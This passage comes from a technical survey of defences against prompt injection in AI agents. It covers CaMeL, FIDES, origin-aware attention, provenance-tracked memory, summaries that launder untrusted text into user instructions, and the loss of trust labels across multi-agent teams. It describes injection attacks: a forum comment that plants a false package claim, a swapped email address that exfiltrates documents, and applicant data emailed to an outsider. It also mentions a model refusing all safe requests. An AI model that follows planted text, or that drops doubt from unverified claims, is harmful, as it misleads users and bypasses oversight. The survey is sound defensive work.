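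If the harness labels text by host, the stranger's false statement is still attributed to the maintainers when it reaches the install command. Labelling by contributor stops the statement there, but it also blocks the package that the maintainers recommended, because the summary mixes the two texts. The harness could avoid this by having the model summarise each contributor's text in a separate call, so that the maintainers' recommendation stays trusted and the agent can install the usual package. However, a model that never sees both texts together cannot notice that they disagree.

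Labeling by contributor can also support more trust than labeling by host. If a maintainer of the usual package announces a new version on a public forum, labeling by host gives the announcement the same label as any other forum post, while labeling by contributor can attribute it to the maintainer if the harness can verify the account.

Labeling text by contributor requires knowing who wrote it, but current fetch tools don't return an author field. Someone has to mark which parts of a page outsiders can write, as Nikolić's team did by hand for three large sites.

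### CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a harness that separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the data that tools return, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads outside text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

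For the web shop, the plan might have three lines:

1. Fetch the manual page and store it as *page*.
2. Have the quarantined model find the recommended library in *page* and store its name as *name*.
3. Install *name*.

The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. Because *name* came from *page*, it inherits the page's sources. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

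A command in the stranger's comment cannot add a step to this plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the page. The comment can still change the value of *name*. Willison's earlier design, which also used a privileged and a quarantined model but had no tags, had this flaw (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In that design, an attacker who could write in a user's meeting notes could replace a colleague's email address and receive a confidential document.

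The tags close this gap only if the policy trusts the right sources. A policy that trusts the manual's domain would allow the substitute, and one that accepts package names only from the user runs into the catalogue dilemma.

A fixed plan also works poorly for some tasks. A developer might ask the agent to follow the manual's setup instructions, but the privileged model cannot plan steps it is not allowed to read. Even in simpler tasks, it must know each tool's output format in advance.

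CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so a forbidden step may also go undetected until the end of a long task. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a formal model and check it before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives the offending sequence of steps and can write a better plan. Rules that depend on actual values still can't be checked until the plan runs.

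### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, a common test for these defences, has 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with instructions planted in the data the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026), written by the developers of a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. When there was no attack, however, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system.

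Much of the loss comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how the fixed plan alone, with no policies, affects the success rate of newer models. The benchmark consists of professional tasks that one agent divides among several others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Both have successors, which may lose less because stronger models write better plans.

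Stronger models may also need CaMeL less. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on unprotected GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Fable 5 and none for GPT-5.5. But these were the benchmark's standard attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model in a large earlier test.

Running two models also uses more tokens. *CapLite* (2026), which presents another rival system, reports that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task on small models, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. It let through 20 of 13,935 attacks.

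### FIDES hides what would lower the label

FIDES, the system that Costa's team built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. It handles untrusted data as follows:

1. When a tool returns a result, the harness labels each field, such as an email's sender or body.
2. If a field has a lower label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
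3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it lowers the label of the whole conversation.
4. Before each tool call, a fixed program compares the labels with the policy and allows or blocks the call.

For example, an agent can forward an email without opening it, because the email did not influence the decision to forward it. If the agent opens the email to find out what to do next, the policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

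A FIDES policy can also depend on how much information an answer could carry. A quarantined model that may answer only yes or no can hardly pass on a planted command, so a policy can accept its answer even when it comes from untrusted text. But as with the defence by Nikolić's team, a short answer can still be false.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column is the plain average of the other four.

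| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with policy | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Without a policy, 152 attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded. With a policy, the researchers counted no successful attacks on either agent. Hiding data in variables recovered only a small part of the task completion lost to the policy, at least with GPT-4o. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policy. Some tasks also held FIDES back because labels could not help with them. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is much like setting up software from a manual.

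Two choices in the experiment make the zero less reassuring. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks targeted, but a developer on the open web has no such list. They also reclassified some attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, including ones that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. An attack by content can do harm just by changing the text if the user relies on it.

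FIDES can use many tokens because it sends the model the full history again at every step. In a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a design like CaMeL's added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, while one like FIDES added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens. The two designs completed similar numbers of tasks.

### Putting origin into the model

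CaMeL and FIDES leave the language model unchanged, but *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) modifies the model so that it receives the origin of every token. The harness assigns each token to one of four rings: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user's messages and 3 for outside content.

In an ordinary language model, how much token *i* draws on token *j* depends on a score calculated from their contents. The new design adds a term for their origins:

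Score = (*h*(*i*) · *h*(*j*)) ÷ √*d* + *b*(*r*(*i*), *r*(*j*))

Here *h*(*i*) and *h*(*j*) are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens, *d* is the length of those lists, and *r*(*i*) and *r*(*j*) are the tokens' rings. Training makes *b*(1, 3) strongly negative, so the model's own output draws less on outside content. It leaves *b*(1, 2) near zero, so the user's messages keep their full effect. The model also adds a learned marker to each token to show its ring, and a learned multiplier keeps this marker from fading in later layers. During training, the model first learns what the rings mean and then learns to resist planted instructions.

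Attacks on the altered models almost never succeeded across four sets of planted instructions, and the models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. The rings address the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, because an attacker who imitates the user's style still cannot change the ring that the harness assigns.

For the manual page, however, the rings separate text no more finely than labels by host do, because the maintainers' text and the stranger's comment both come from outside and so both belong to ring 3. The training also aims to suppress commands, not factual claims, so the false statement about the usual package can still influence the answer. Developers who rent a model from a company cannot make these changes themselves. A learned bias also only makes a bad action less likely, whereas the interpreter in CaMeL can block it.

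### Putting origin into memory

Many agents save notes between sessions, and a note can outlast the page it came from. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a memory in which every note carries a signature and a list of the notes it derives from. They sort sources into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Trusted | The user's requests, and notes that the user has authorised |
| Semi-trusted | Results from audited tools, which are authentic but may contain an attacker's text |
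| External | Web pages, other people's documents, messages from agents outside the user's control |

The middle tier describes writable sources well. An answer from the documentation service Context7 does come from Context7, but a stranger may have written the entry. MemLineage stores a trust level with each note, but has no separate level for this tier. Its levels are trusted, derived from trusted notes, derived from untrusted notes, and external, so a tool's answer has to go into one of these.

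Signatures alone would not stop the stranger's comment, because once the agent writes a note that the usual package is abandoned, it signs that note with a genuine signature. MemLineage therefore estimates how strongly each earlier note influenced the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the influence exceeds a threshold, the new note inherits the untrusted label. The agent can still recall the note, but a gate blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

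The threshold is hard to set because influence can fade with each rewriting. In one of the researchers' schedules, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link has a strength of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 would catch the first four links but miss the fifth, so the note would lose its untrusted label. For chains of five links, the researchers recommend a threshold of at most 0.10. But a lower threshold also marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

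In a scripted test with three kinds of attack on memory, signatures alone stopped one kind and MemLineage stopped all three. In a small test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a setup the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, attacks succeeded in all six cases with signatures alone and in none with MemLineage. With the ordinary setup, only one of the six succeeded even without a defence. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but give little evidence of how well it estimates influence in a long real project.

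### How labels get lost

When a long session fills the context window, coding agents replace the conversation with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026), a study from the security company Pixee, tested whether nine open-source harnesses keep track of who said what when they do this. Five of them turned the conversation into plain text before summarising it, and in 87% to 100% of tests on these five, text from an outside source appeared in the summary as the user's instruction. This happened in 0% of tests on the other four, which include Codex and Gemini CLI and kept each speaker's role in a separate data field.

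The same models wrote the summaries in both groups, so the harness made the difference. The false attribution was still there after five rounds of repeated summarising. In a small test with an OpenAI model, agents acted on a false approval as often as on a genuine one, in five of five runs with a medium-length history and two of five with a long one.

A rule in the prompt against following planted instructions stopped only 13% to 25% of the false attributions. A check in the harness's code, which compared the summary with what the user had typed, caught 77% and wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate content. Nobody has tested the check against an attacker who knows how it works, and the 2% comes from only four harmless sessions. Keeping roles in separate fields is the better fix, because the harness then keeps the information that the check has to reconstruct.

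Even without an attacker, a summary can also keep a claim and drop the doubt attached to it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) had language models approve or refuse other agents' actions. Each of 40 risky actions came with a note that somebody had authorised it, with words marking this claim as unverified. When Hu removed only those words, approval rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

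Ordinary processing often removes such words. The models that summarised messages dropped the doubt in 10% to 13% of cases, and those that compressed notes for memory dropped it in 36% to 90%. When Hu ran a summariser, a memory and a monitor in sequence, the monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the mark was intact. Most of the models were small and several years old, and current ones may preserve doubts better. But when Hu tested a better summariser, which kept the wording about verification 98% of the time, the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions.

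In Clark and Wilson's terms, each time an agent drops "unverified" from a claim, it upgrades the claim's label without a certified procedure. The agent in the web-shop example might first write "a commenter says the usual package is abandoned" and later shorten this to "the usual package is abandoned". Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, where a summariser cannot paraphrase it away. However, the mark alone can make a model too cautious. With it in place, Qwen2.5-14B also refused all 16 safe requests in the test.

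Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The first two agents handled a planted instruction in the database as data, so it did no harm there. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the sending agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

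The researchers fixed this by giving each agent separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps tool output out of the instruction channel. No attack in their test succeeded after that, but the success rate on professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. If a team's agents come from different companies, all of them would need to adopt the same channels.

Tracking can fail even within a single agent. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL that can reveal a secret, such as whether an account balance is high. Suppose a plan starts with the value "rich" and changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the plan skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the value as secret, even though anyone who sees it learns that the balance is high. They wrote a small programming language for agents and proved, with a proof checker, that its labels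 account for every information flow of this kind. An agent they built in the language resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The proof assumes that the initial labels are correct, so it doesn't cover a case where a page labelled as the maintainers' contains a stranger's comment.

### When almost everything is untrusted

The main objection to integrity labels is that an agent that reads the web will soon have no trusted data left. Co-STORM, one of the research agents described earlier, retrieved about 12 pages per question, and about a sixth of them were user-written. If the user-written pages were spread at random, about 89% of questions would involve at least one, and under Biba's rule the whole report would then be labeled untrusted. A label that applies to nearly everything doesn't help an agent decide what to trust, and developers may turn the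 policy off if it keeps blocking actions.

Finer labels reduce the problem by keeping one bad paragraph from affecting the rest of a page. FIDES benefits from labelling each field of an email separately, and separate summaries would let the maintainers' recommendation on the manual page keep its trusted label. Site owners or whoever builds the harness have to mark these parts, and a redesign of the site can make the marks wrong. Costa and colleagues describe another method, which estimates which inputs influenced an answer and then generates the answer again from those inputs only. This takes extra model calls, and if the estimate misses an input, an untrusted text gets a trusted label.

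Another reply is to restrict only actions that can do serious harm. In the FIDES results, the policy's effect depended on which tools the tasks needed. With the ordinary agent, it did not reduce completion of travel tasks, most of which used tools that the policy allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text. It cut completion from 99% to 38% on banking tasks, which often moved money or changed passwords. Somebody has to classify every tool, which is awkward for a coding agent because the command line can do everything from listing files to deleting them. The classification can also miss indirect harm. Costa's team treats answers to the user as harmless, but a false statement in an answer can lead the user to install the substitute by hand.

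The harness can also ask the user to approve a blocked action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks therefore understate the value of labels. Labelled agents complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, but only if nobody can approve blocked actions. Many real agents already ask before every consequential step, and labels can show which of these questions are unnecessary. In the paper's tests, basic labels reduced interruptions by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

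Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the policy into account when it plans. It can ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user endorses the email once, and the agent does all ten. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced interruptions by a factor of up to 1.9.

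Asking the user fewer questions should reduce fatigue, but each answer matters more. A developer who endorses the manual page because the top half looks right also endorses the comment below it. Kolluri and colleagues counted interruptions during harmless tasks and assumed that the user would approve, so their figures do not measure how often people endorse a bad text. Most testers in the Anthropic study described earlier failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command, and a false sentence in a long page is harder to spot.

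The remaining reply is to upgrade labels narrowly, after a check, as Clark and Wilson proposed. Each upgrade should cover one claim for one purpose. For the usual package, a fixed program could read the latest release date from the registry and mark that date as trusted. The agent could then use the date when deciding whether the package is still active, while the comment stayed untrusted. A pre-install check could upgrade a package name in the same way, but only for the claim "this package exists and is not new", since the substitute might pass the check too.

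An attacker can exploit any upgrade, so reviewers need to be able to find them all. Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES because its exceptions for short answers make it hard to tell an intended upgrade from a leak. In their language, each upgrade is an explicit command in the program. Writing the checks is the larger burden, because each kind of claim needs its own check, supplied by someone other than the agent that would act on the result.
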